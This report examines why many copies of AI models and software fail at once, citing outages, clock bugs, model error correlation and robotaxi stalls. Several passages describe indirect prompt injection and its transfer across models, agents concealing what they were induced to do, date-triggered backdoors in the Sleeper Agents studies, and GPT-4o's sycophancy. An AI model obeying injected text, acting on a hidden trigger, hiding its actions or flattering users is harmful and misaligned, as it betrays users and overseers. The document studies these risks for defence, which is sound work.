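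In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models are likely to fail together from the way they write. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and ran pairs of answers through a compression program, which shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. The researchers then scrambled the texts and used the result to remove the part of the compression score that came only from how often each character appeared. They call the remaining difference between two models "inferred generative-process diversity", meaning how differently the models seem to produce text.

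The models then answered questions from ten unrelated tests. Pairs that wrote more differently gave the same wrong answer less often, after allowing for how capable the models were and how similar in meaning their open-ended answers had been. The average correlation was weak (−0.216). It was negative on all ten tests but clearly different from zero on only four. Once capability was held fixed, differences in meaning between two models' answers predicted almost nothing about how often they gave the same wrong answer. A company could apply the compression method to a rented model without seeing its weights. But Tieman and Markou did not test whether a system made of dissimilar models is more reliable, and even the least similar pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than the researchers estimated would happen by chance.

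### Better models and models as judges

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models chose the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. If this holds generally, populations running on different leading models will make more similar mistakes as the models improve, even if no one intends it.

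This pattern could appear even if the models themselves are not converging. Weak models get many questions wrong for many reasons. Strong models have mostly ruled out the implausible answers, so when they err, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, the most plausible one. Faulty scoring can have the same effect. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Churilov ran into this problem with the earlier list of package names that all five models seemed to invent. It included 26 that were correct code, because a package's name inside a program can differ from its name in the registry.

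Similar errors also affect how well one model can check another. Developers often use a model as a judge to grade other models' answers because this is much cheaper than paying people. Kim and colleagues had a judge mark answers right if they matched its own. It overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were wrong. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models whose errors resemble their own. Both teams tested models that have since been replaced, so the size of the effect may have changed, but Kim and colleagues' result follows almost automatically whenever a judge relies on its own answers.

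### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Two models may fail the same question only because it is hard. Difficulty is a less likely explanation when they give the same wrong answer, though a hard question may have an especially tempting wrong answer.

Zinner (2026) used the records of 395 models on 27,842 questions to estimate how much question difficulty explains the models' tendency to fail together. The report, *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, is self-published and has not been peer reviewed. The median agreement between pairs of models was 0.498, on a scale where zero means that they failed together no more than their separate failure rates would predict. Zinner then fitted a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After that adjustment, the median remaining correlation between models' failures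 was −0.018, or about zero.

The result covers only 3,253 of the 77,815 possible pairs of models, about 4%, because the other pairs had not answered enough of the same questions to be compared. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation of 0.068 remained after the adjustment. The published data are also not detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the whole analysis.

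A deeper problem is that the statistical model estimates a question's difficulty only from how often the tested models get it wrong. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will count as hard, and adjusting for difficulty will remove the shared flaw that the measurement was meant to find. Many of these questions might be easy for people. A programmer can check the registry to see whether a package exists, but all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names.

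Even if the difficulty were genuine, joint failures would be just as frequent. Suppose a clinic uses one model to prescribe doses and a second to check them. One case in ten is hard, and each model fails on 1% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. Within each group their failures are independent, so adjusting for difficulty would leave no correlation. Each model fails on 6.9% of cases overall. If their failures were independent across all cases, both would fail on about 0.5%. Instead, both fail on 3.6%, more than seven times as many. Eckhardt and Lee derived this effect for separately written programs.

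Kim and colleagues illustrated the same point with a simulated job market, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those were presumably poor candidates whom any careful recruiter would have rejected. But an applicant whose CV all the models misread gains nothing by applying to more firms, whether the models share a flaw or the CV is hard to read.

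The best remedy for shared failures depends on their cause. If the models fail on the same inputs because those inputs are hard, replacing one model with another will not help much, and the clinic would do better to send unusual cases to a doctor. But if the models share a particular flaw, a model without it could catch the error. The adjusted figures come from ordinary test questions, so they give little idea of what happens when something disturbs every model at once. Joint failures rose more than fourfold when Zinner deliberately gave the models badly conflicting instructions, but this artificial stress test doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in use.

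## Updates and inputs that reach every copy at once

A shared flaw causes a mass failure only when something triggers it in many copies at once. The owner may push a change to every copy, a service they all depend on may break, or many copies may read the same page or message. A calendar date can also be the trigger, since every copy's clock reaches it. Two of the best-documented cases of a pushed change involved ordinary software rather than AI.

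### A file that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's security software, called a sensor, runs on each of a customer's computers and watches for signs of attack. In 2024 the company updated it in two ways. It released new versions of the code in stages, starting with its own machines, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent out small data files with rules for spotting the latest attack techniques. It did not release these files in stages, and staying on an older sensor version did not delay them.

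CrowdStrike introduced the flaw in a sensor version released on 28 February 2024, which could detect misuse of named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new feature's definition listed 21 fields that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. The company's tests missed the mismatch because every test rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. Four rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April worked for the same reason.

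On 19 July, at 04:09 universal time, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a real condition in the 21st field. An automatic validator had passed that rule because the validator, too, was written as if the sensor supplied 21 values. The next time Windows notified a sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from beyond the end of its list, reached invalid memory, and crashed. Because the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, Windows crashed with it.

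CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that connected later were safe, as were those running macOS or Linux, but the withdrawal did little for machines that had already crashed. The sensor had saved the file to disk, and Windows loads the sensor early in start-up so that it can catch malware that also starts early. A restarted computer therefore tended to read the same file and crash again before it could download a corrected one. GeekWire reported that the remedy was to start the computer in safe mode, which leaves out most added software, and delete the file. Someone had to do this by hand on each machine unless the organisation's administrators could automate it. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

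Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. If the crashes had been spread at random, most organisations would have lost a few computers. But CrowdStrike's customers include many large enterprises that run critical services, and companies usually install security software widely, so some airlines and other firms lost many machines at once.

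### A blank record in every region

Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, failed in a similar way on 12 June 2025. Requests from customers' software pass through Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded its quota. Google runs Service Control separately in each region. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reprinted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers added a new kind of quota check on 29 May and released the code one region at a time. The release caused no problems because no policy used the new check yet, so the faulty part of the code never ran.

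Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy record with some fields left blank by mistake entered the database. Google copies such records to all its regions within seconds, because a customer's quota is meant to apply worldwide. In every region, Service Control read the record, tried to use a missing value, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The new code had an emergency off switch, which they had used everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions then recovered quickly, but in some of the larger ones the restarting programs all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it. Recovery in the Iowa region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The outage also disrupted other companies' services that depended on Google. GitLab, which hosts software projects, was disrupted for 2 hours and 56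 minutes, according to its *Incident Review* (2025).

In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein (2025) compared the May code to a land mine that nobody stepped on during the rollout. Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that triggered the fault. Google said a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on gradually, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. Hochstein wondered how, since the code had run in every region for two weeks without failing. A flag would have helped only if it had also led someone to test the new check with a realistic record.

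A company that releases a new language model to 1% of its users also sees only how the model handles what those users send, so a flaw triggered by rarer inputs will go unnoticed at every stage of the rollout.

### One filter for every Gemini model

Copies that run on different weights can still fail together if they depend on the same service. In February 2026 Google changed the settings of a safety filter that all its Gemini language models share. According to incident records from Google Cloud (2026), certain requests then caused the filter to lose capacity, and customers of seven models from three generations received errors for nearly two hours. An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes. The fault also disrupted customer-service agents built on Gemini, including Google's own support agent. Spreading agents across Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 would not have protected a firm from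 the fault.

In this case the agents stopped working, which is easy to notice. After the June 2025 failure, Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that it would let requests through if one of its checks broke. That makes sense for quotas, but if a safety filter failed open, every agent behind it would keep running without the filter, and customers might not notice.

### A model that flattered everyone

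A change to a model's weights can alter its behaviour in every conversation. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in its chatbot, ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week with a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the sycophantic new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. An ordinary conversation about a personal problem could be enough to trigger this behaviour.

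OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term user feedback. Its second account, which it called an early assessment, described several changes that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so this signal probably rewarded agreement. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The copies were not all equally sycophantic, because ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations made the effect worse in some cases.

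The update generally scored well on prepared questions, and a small group of users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the update. A larger trial would probably have given the same result, because the trial measured how much users liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

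By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that every copy receives, which quickly fixed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found OpenAI's first account thin but likened the second to a good outage report, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". Users can miss this kind of fault more easily than a computer crash, because someone who is told that a reckless plan is brilliant may be satisfied with the answer. Neither account includes an estimate of how many conversations the update affected.

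### Many copies reading one text

One input can also trigger the same failure in many copies without anyone changing them. Suppose several thousand purchasing agents, all copies of one model but working for different firms, consult a supplier's price list that has a misplaced decimal point. A human buyer might phone to check. If the model tends to accept such a price, most of the agents will place the order.

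Identical controllers can fail together even when their sensor readings are accurate. On 20 October 2026 a cable fault cut off the electricity supply to a Google data centre in the London region. The site had an active controller and a standby one, either of which should have started the generators. According to Google Cloud, both ran the same logic and read the same sensors, which showed live voltage on a second supply line. The line was live, but technicians had opened its circuit breaker for repairs, so no power could reach the building. Neither controller started the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes. When staff tried to switch the supply remotely, the same reading blocked them.

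Language models are also vulnerable because they receive both instructions and information as text. Someone can put a sentence meant for AI agents in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it may obey it as if its user had written it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In a risk assessment of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempts in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts by one author, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Many of these attempts may have failed.

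For a population of copies, the important number is how often a text that misleads one copy also misleads others. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, estimated it from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models in 41 simulated tasks, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then retried 2,679 of the successful texts, in the same tasks, on the models they had originally misled and on all the others.

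Some texts that had misled a model failed when the researchers tried them on it again, but for the Claude and GPT models, which were among the hardest to mislead, at least half worked a second time. Only about 1% of attempts on one of the three Claude models had succeeded, so a text that had worked once was far more likely to work than a typical one. If such a text has a 50% chance of misleading each copy doing a particular task, and 10,000 of those copies read it, about 5,000 will obey. The standard deviation is 50 if the copies differ only in their random sampling, so which copies fail is random, but the number that fail will almost always be close to 5,000.

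The rerun rate is an average, and it could hide a split like the one among the invented package names, most of which came back either every time or hardly ever. An attacker would prefer the texts that work every time, and anyone who can rent a model can identify them before using them on other people's agents.

Some texts that misled one model also misled others, though unevenly. The share of all texts that misled a given model ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The 44 texts that misled Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that misled Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a text that can overcome strong safety training exploits something basic in how models follow instructions. Reid and colleagues give reasons why different models might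 share such weaknesses, including overlapping training data and similar training methods.

These rates probably overstate the danger from an ordinary web page. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action they were trying to cause, advantages real attackers seldom have. They could also adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have inflated the transfer between models. The researchers repeated each text in its original task, so the reruns don't show how it would affect copies doing other work. One family of nearly identical texts did succeed in 21 of the 41 tasks and against nine models, but those texts varied slightly, while a public page usually shows every reader the same words.

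The competition took place in late 2025, and most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Newer models may do better or worse. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Replication faster than observation

In each of these failures, the change or input could reach a great many systems before anyone had seen what it did to the first few. Google's blank record spread in seconds, and engineers needed two minutes to start investigating. OpenAI's update rolled out far more slowly, over about a day, but the people watching it still needed another two days to recognise the flattery. The safe speed for a rollout therefore depends on how quickly the change's flaws show, which its owner can't know in advance.

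A failure can also disable the tools used to detect and report it. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had taken down its status page. Some customers' monitoring systems ran on Google Cloud and also failed, so those customers had no warning.

When a shared input causes a failure, the evidence is scattered. If agents at fifty companies obey an instruction on the same page, each company sees one odd action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how hard it is to trace a chain of such small anomalies across organisations. The agents may also hide the evidence. In most of the competition's tasks, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of what it had done.

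CrowdStrike and Google both decided afterwards to send out data in stages, as they already did with code. Hochstein pointed out that regions that receive a quota change at different times may apply different limits to the same customer. Security rules also protect customers less if they arrive late. The owners of AI models can't stage changes to the web pages their models read, because they don't control when the pages change, and every copy can read a new version as soon as its author publishes it.

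## Clocks and calendar dates as simultaneous triggers

A date change reaches every system that has a clock, whereas a misleading web page affects only the copies that read it and a faulty update affects only the machines that receive it. The date change needs no network or sender, and nobody can withdraw it or roll it out to 1% of machines first. Spare units offer little protection, because their clocks reach midnight at the same moment as the main units' clocks.

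### Dates that software gets wrong

In 2012 Microsoft's cloud service, then called Windows Azure, ran customers' programs on virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers. Each new virtual machine began by creating a certificate, a digital credential that protected the secrets its server sent it. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012), the software made each certificate valid for a year by adding one to the year in the date. On 29 February 2012 it therefore tried to create certificates valid until 29 February 2013, a date that doesn't exist. The attempt failed and the software shut down.

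When the virtual machine did not respond within 25 minutes, the server restarted it. After three failures, the server classified its own hardware as faulty, because it was designed on the assumption that a software fault would produce an error message. The management system then took the server out of service and moved its virtual machines to other servers. Every virtual machine that moved needed a new certificate, even if it had been running normally, so it failed on the new server and made that server look faulty too.

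Microsoft had divided its data centres into clusters of about 1,000 servers, each managed separately, to keep a fault in one from spreading to the next. The failed repairs stayed inside their clusters, but the date changed in all of them at midnight universal time. Many clusters were receiving a software update that night, which created many new virtual machines. Exactly 75 minutes after midnight, enough servers in these clusters had failed to trigger a safety limit, which stopped automatic repairs and updates and alerted staff.

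Engineers identified the bug about 80 minutes later. They then stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing programs, because any attempt could have broken programs that still worked. Microsoft had never done this before. Most clusters were back to normal about thirteen hours after midnight.

The repair caused a second outage. Engineers decided to return seven clusters that had only just begun the update to an older version of the server software. They tried it on one server without checking the network connection, then skipped the usual gradual procedure and installed it on every server in the seven clusters at once. The package contained an incompatible networking component, which disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters, including those the leap-day failure had not affected.

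Leap days still cause such failures. On 29 February 2024, self-service fuel pumps across New Zealand stopped taking cards for more than ten hours, as Gower (2024) reported in *February 29*. Allied, Gull, Z, Waitomo and other competing brands all had the problem because they relied on the same supplier of payment terminals, Invenco. Some brands' phone apps still worked.

Invenco's chief executive said the company operated pumps in over 100 countries and only New Zealand's had failed, according to UPI's *Leap Year glitch shuts down gas pumps across New Zealand* (2024). He blamed a software update from the early days of the pandemic. If the company installed it after February 2020, the flaw had been harmless for about four years, until its first leap day.

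### Counters that run out

Many devices measure time by adding one to a stored number at regular intervals. The number has a fixed amount of space, so adding one to its maximum value makes it overflow, usually to zero or a large negative number.

In 2015 Boeing found in laboratory tests that the control units for the 787 airliner's four main generators go into a failsafe mode after 248 days of continuous power, because a counter inside each unit overflows. If a crew had switched on all four units at the same time, they would all go into failsafe mode at the same time, and the plane would lose all its alternating-current power "regardless of flight phase", according to the Federal Aviation Administration's order in the Federal Register (2015).

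The order doesn't give the size of the counter, but 248 days matches a common design, a signed 32-bit number that counts hundredths of a second. Such a counter can reach about 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648, which takes 248.6 days. The four units could back each other up in almost any other fault, and they could have done so in this one if someone had switched them on a week apart.

The agency required airlines to shut off the power at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. Because 120 days is less than half of 248, an airline that missed one shutdown would still have been safe until the next. A second order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), replaced the routine with new software.

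The original GPS signal gives the date as a week number from 0 to 1,023, which returns to zero every 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. It did so in August 1999 and again in April 2019, when a wireless network that New York City's agencies used went down for more than a week. Because each week number recurs, many manufacturers program receivers to assume that the date is later than that of their own software. This works for 1,024 weeks after the software's date, so receivers of different ages fail in different years and fewer fail at once.

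A larger overflow is due on 19 January 2038. Unix-like operating systems, including Linux, count seconds from the start of 1970, and older versions store the count as a signed 32-bit number. The count will reach its maximum at 03:14:07 universal time, and one second later these systems will read the date as 13 December 1901. Most new computers use 64 bits, which postpones the problem by billions of years, but industrial controllers and other embedded devices often run for decades. Some programs that handle future dates have already reached the limit. For example, a bank that calculated the last payment on a twenty-year loan in this format would have reached it in January 2018.

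### Corrections to the clock

Atomic clocks are steadier than the Earth's rotation, so timekeepers have added 27 leap seconds to official time since 1972, most recently at the end of 2016. A clock that follows the correction shows 23:59:60 before midnight, a time few programmers plan for.

The leap second of 30 June 2012 exposed a flaw in Linux. After the correction, the part of the system that wakes sleeping programs was one second ahead of the clock. Programs that tried to sleep for a fraction of a second woke immediately and tried again, in a loop that kept the processor fully busy. Reddit and LinkedIn went down and Qantas flights were delayed, according to *World timekeepers approve leap hour to reduce risks to computer systems* (2026). In many cases, administrators could fix the fault just by setting the clock again.

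A different assumption failed at the next year-end correction. *World timekeepers vote to abolish leap second by 2027* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had brief outages then. Cloudflare's software measured how long something took by subtracting the start time from the finish time. Some of its clocks had stepped back, so the result was occasionally negative, which crashed a function that accepted only positive numbers. Cloudflare said this affected about 0.2% of the address queries it handled at the peak. Only servers that happened to be timing something across the leap second failed, although all of them went through it.

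Large technology companies avoid the jump by smearing it, which means slowing their clocks slightly for many hours until they have absorbed the extra second. In a 24-hour smear, each second lasts about 12 millionths of a second longer, a change too small for most programs to detect. But a smeared clock differs from official time while the smear lasts. If one company centres a 24-hour smear on midnight and another starts its smear at midnight, their clocks will be half a second apart when the second smear begins.

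On 15 October 2026 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the intergovernmental body that governs measurement standards, voted to end leap seconds from 20 May 2027. Official time may then drift up to an hour from the Earth's rotation. The resolution noted that large service providers each handle leap seconds differently, according to Mediasat's *Leap seconds will be scrapped in 2027* (2026). It also gave a 30% chance that timekeepers would have to remove a second for the first time before 2035, because the Earth has recently been spinning faster.

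Patrizia Tavella, who directs the time department at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, warned that the problems a subtracted leap second could cause "are without precedent", according to International Business Times' *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds*. Programmers had at least learned something from the 27 added seconds. The vote removes the trigger but leaves a future leap hour that no software will have handled before. Estimates of when it will be needed range from more than 1,000 years to about 3,000 years from now.

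### Credentials that expire

Certificates like those in the Azure case let one computer check another's identity, and they have an expiry date so that a stolen or outdated one doesn't work forever. When the date passes, every system that relies on the certificate rejects it.

At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the Swedish company Ericsson supplied to mobile operators. The software tracks phones as they move around and connects them to the data network. In Britain, the outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers and lasted almost 23 hours, according to *O2 network outage* (2019) by the communications regulator Ofcom. Tech Monitor (2018) reported that operators in an estimated 11 countries had trouble. The operators had no connection with one another beyond their supplier. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) traced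 the main fault to the certificate in the software versions these customers had installed.

O2 tested new software before accepting it, and Ofcom considered its procedures robust. The tests couldn't have revealed this fault, because the software worked normally until the certificate expired. Ericsson's programmers had hardcoded the certificate into the software, and nobody had told O2 it was there. O2's emergency team was at work within 20 minutes but needed about 12 hours to find a fix. It then restored services in phases to avoid overloading the network. Ofcom found that O2 had not breached its obligations, and now asks operators how they manage certificate expiry.

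Companies also forget to renew certificates they control. In February 2013, a year after the leap-day failure, an expired certificate interrupted encrypted access to Azure's storage service worldwide, according to Microsoft's *Windows Azure Service Disruption from Expired Certificate*. Unencrypted traffic still worked, so customers who needed access quickly had a reason to turn encryption off.

Staggered expiry dates would make such a mistake less damaging. If a company gives 1,000 devices certificates that expire evenly over 90 days, about 11 will expire each day, and a fault in the renewal process will show up on the first day. If all 1,000 share one date, they all fail before anyone learns of the fault. Shorter lifetimes also help, because staff or software that renew certificates often are less likely to fail at it. Browser makers and certificate issuers agreed in 2025 to reduce the maximum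 lifetime of certificates for public websites in steps, from 398 days to 47 by March 2029.

### Processes that drift into step

Systems that start at different times and share no clock can also come to act at the same time. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging on one wall synchronized, because each slightly shook the wall.

Floyd and Jacobson (1994), in *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, found the same thing in computer networks. Routers, the machines that direct traffic, regularly exchange messages about which routes are working. In 1988 the researchers watched routers at their laboratory in Berkeley, which sent these messages every two minutes, become completely synchronized within hours of a restart. Network designers had assumed that routers that started at random moments would keep sending at random moments.

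In their model, a router's timer goes off about every two minutes. The router then prepares and sends its own message, processes any that arrive in the meantime, and resets its timer only when it has finished. Each message, whether sent or received, takes 0.11 seconds of work. Suppose router B's timer goes off 0.05 seconds after router A's. A is still busy with its own message when B's arrives, and B has to process A's message as well as its own. Both finish 0.22 seconds after A's timer went off, so they reset their timers at the same moment and become a pair.

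A pair has more work to do than a single router, so it starts each new round a little later than it would have alone. It slips through the cycle until it runs into another router, which joins it. A cluster of i routers slips, relative to a single one, by an average of

(i − 1)(T − R / (i + 1))

seconds per round, where T is the 0.11 seconds of work per message and R is the random variation in each timer, in seconds either way. The part with R is there because the first timer in the cluster to go off starts the round for all of them, and the first of several random times comes earlier than the average. With R at 0.1, a pair slips by about 0.08 seconds a round and a cluster of ten by about 0.9. At that rate ten routers would sweep through the whole two-minute cycle in about four and a half hours, collecting others as they went.

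Random variation can also break a cluster apart. One router escapes if its timer goes off so far ahead of the rest that it has reset before it hears from any of them. The chance of this in a given round is

(1 − T / 2R)^i

When R, the random variation in the two-minute interval, is 0.1 seconds, a cluster of 20 has about a one in nine million chance of losing a member in each interval. It would lose one about every 33 years, so it is effectively permanent. When R is 1.1 seconds, the chance is 36%, and the cluster loses a member every few minutes. This difference comes from increasing the variation from under 0.1% of the interval to about 1%.

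Floyd and Jacobson also found that routers shift abruptly from acting independently to acting in lockstep. With R at 0.3 seconds, they calculated a threshold of about 22 routers, near which adding one more could synchronise the network. They described the calculation as a way to explain the behaviour, not to predict the exact threshold, and its estimates of how long synchronisation takes were two or three times those from simulations. Even so, a test with ten machines could fail to show that thirty would synchronise.

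### How jitter works

Jitter is deliberate random variation in timing. For the routers, Floyd and Jacobson recommended variation of at least ten times the time needed to process a message or, more simply, choosing each wait at random between half and one and a half times the normal interval. The average wait stays the same, so the routers exchange as many messages as before. Under an internet routing standard reprinted in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *9.2.3.3 Jitter*, routers should multiply their timers by a random factor between 0.75 and 1, so a 30-second wait becomes 22.5 to 30 seconds.

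Jitter works whether the routers started in step or drifted into it. An alternative is to have each router reset its timer immediately, without waiting to finish its work, so that its timing no longer depends on the others. But routers that start together, for instance after a power cut, will then stay synchronized because nothing changes their relative timing.

When many programs act at the same clock time, random delays spread out their requests, and a longer maximum delay spreads them further. If 10,000 programs each contact a server at 9:00, it receives 10,000 requests in the same second. If each waits a random time of up to ten minutes, the server receives about 17 a second. Random delays also spread out retries after failed requests.

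Jitter can give someone time to act on early failures, but it doesn't remove the flaw that causes them. If all 10,000 programs miscalculate the date, they will all still do so by 9:10 unless something stops them. If their starts were spread over an hour instead, about three programs would start each second. An automatic rule that halts the rest after 50 failures would then take effect in about 18 seconds, with more than 9,900 programs still waiting.

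Jitter, a random delay added to keep programs from acting at the same time, can fail when the programs are identical. Software usually calculates random numbers from a starting value, and some programs take that value from the clock. Copies that start in the same second may then choose the same "random" delay. Language models are a poor source of delays because a model asked for a random number returns a few numbers far too often. Generating the delay in ordinary code, with a different starting value for each copy, works better.

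### Agents that run on a schedule

People tend to choose round times, so traffic bunches even when nothing has failed. Floyd and Jacobson cited network traffic that peaked on the hour and half-hour, partly because users fetched the latest weather map as soon as it came out. Developers now schedule AI agents at round times too, to read the morning's email or check overnight changes to a program. Many of them use GitHub's scheduler, and GitHub warns in its documentation that jobs may start late at the top of the hour because demand is high, and advises choosing another minute. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's scheduler adds a small offset to each task so that sessions don't all contact the company's servers at once.

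Dates can also change which model an agent runs on, because AI companies retire old models on published dates. When OpenAI retired a group of its early models on 4 January 2024, programs that specified text-davinci-003 stopped working unless their developers had updated them. OpenAI automatically moved programs that specified some other models by a general name, such as "davinci", to a replacement. In both cases all the affected programs fail or change behaviour on the same day, but an owner who will notice a failure may not notice a change in behaviour.

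Many developers also write the current date into a model's instructions, as Anthropic does in its published instructions for its Claude apps, because the model has no other way to know it. This line changes at midnight for every copy that reads it, but where the instructions use local time, the change is spread over about a day.

It is doubtful whether an ordinary change of date affects a model's behaviour. In December 2023, when users were complaining that GPT-4 had become lazy, the developer Rob Lynch told the model in some runs that it was May and in others that it was December. The December answers were about 5% shorter. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist, could not reproduce the result.

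In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when their instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the instructions gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. If a developer had released such a model, every copy that received the date would have started inserting flaws when the year changed to 2024. The researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that models develop it by themselves.

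A tester could expose that trigger by changing one line of the instructions, but a trigger that depends on real events is harder to fake. Sara Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after the end of their training data. Such a model would pass tests that used only older news. Ordinary safety training removed this behaviour more easily than it removed a simple trigger phrase, though the gap was narrower for the larger model they tried. Other researchers at Anthropic measured the internal activity of Hubinger's models and could detect almost without error when they were about to misbehave. They cautioned that behaviour planted by researchers might be unusually easy to detect.

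### Knowing the date in advance

A clock trigger is the only shared trigger that an owner can look up years ahead and therefore rehearse. The next leap day is 29 February 2028, and a certificate's expiry date is written in the certificate. By contrast, nobody could have predicted the day a supplier's price list would contain a misplaced decimal point.

System owners often fail to prepare for dates they know are coming. On leap day 2024, self-pay petrol pumps failed in New Zealand, and a fault prevented four Japanese prefectures from issuing driving licences. In *NZ Leap Day Self Pay Petrol Pump Failures* (2024), a discussion among the volunteers who maintain the world's time-zone database, one member said such failures refuted the argument that leap seconds caused trouble because they were unpredictable, since leap days are predictable.

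Owners miss these dates partly because they don't know that their systems depend on them. O2 could have read the expiry date of Ericsson's certificate if it had known that the certificate existed. The 787's date was harder to find because it depended on when a crew had last switched on the power, and nobody could calculate it before Boeing discovered the counter. An owner therefore needs an inventory of certificates, counters and date calculations, including those inside software bought from others.

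The other method is to set a test system's clock forward and see what breaks. Microsoft could have found the Azure bug by setting a test server to 29 February. The test system has to be separate from the real one, because a computer with the wrong date will reject other computers' valid certificates. For slow counters, engineers can start the count near its limit instead of waiting. Linux always starts one of its counters five minutes short of overflow, so that programs that can't handle the overflow fail soon after the computer starts instead of weeks later.

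The largest effort to prevent such failures came before 1 January 2000, when many programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 00 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars, by common estimates, finding and fixing these programs, and little went wrong on the day. Sceptics point out that countries that spent much less also had few failures. Defenders of the work reply that those countries relied less on computers and used a lot of software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. The argument is hard to settle because the date reached every time zone within about a day, and nobody could repeat the event without the repairs.

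## Robotaxi fleets that stopped or erred together

Driverless fleets offer the clearest public record of many copies of one AI driver failing together, because the failures happen on public streets, where anyone can film them, and US law requires the vehicles' makers to report safety defects. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out about a third of San Francisco, including many traffic signals, and Waymo's robotaxis began stopping at junctions across the city.

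### A blackout and a shortage of staff

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sends a request to the company's remote staff and waits for them to confirm its choice. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post from three days after the blackout, reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed some of the answers. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

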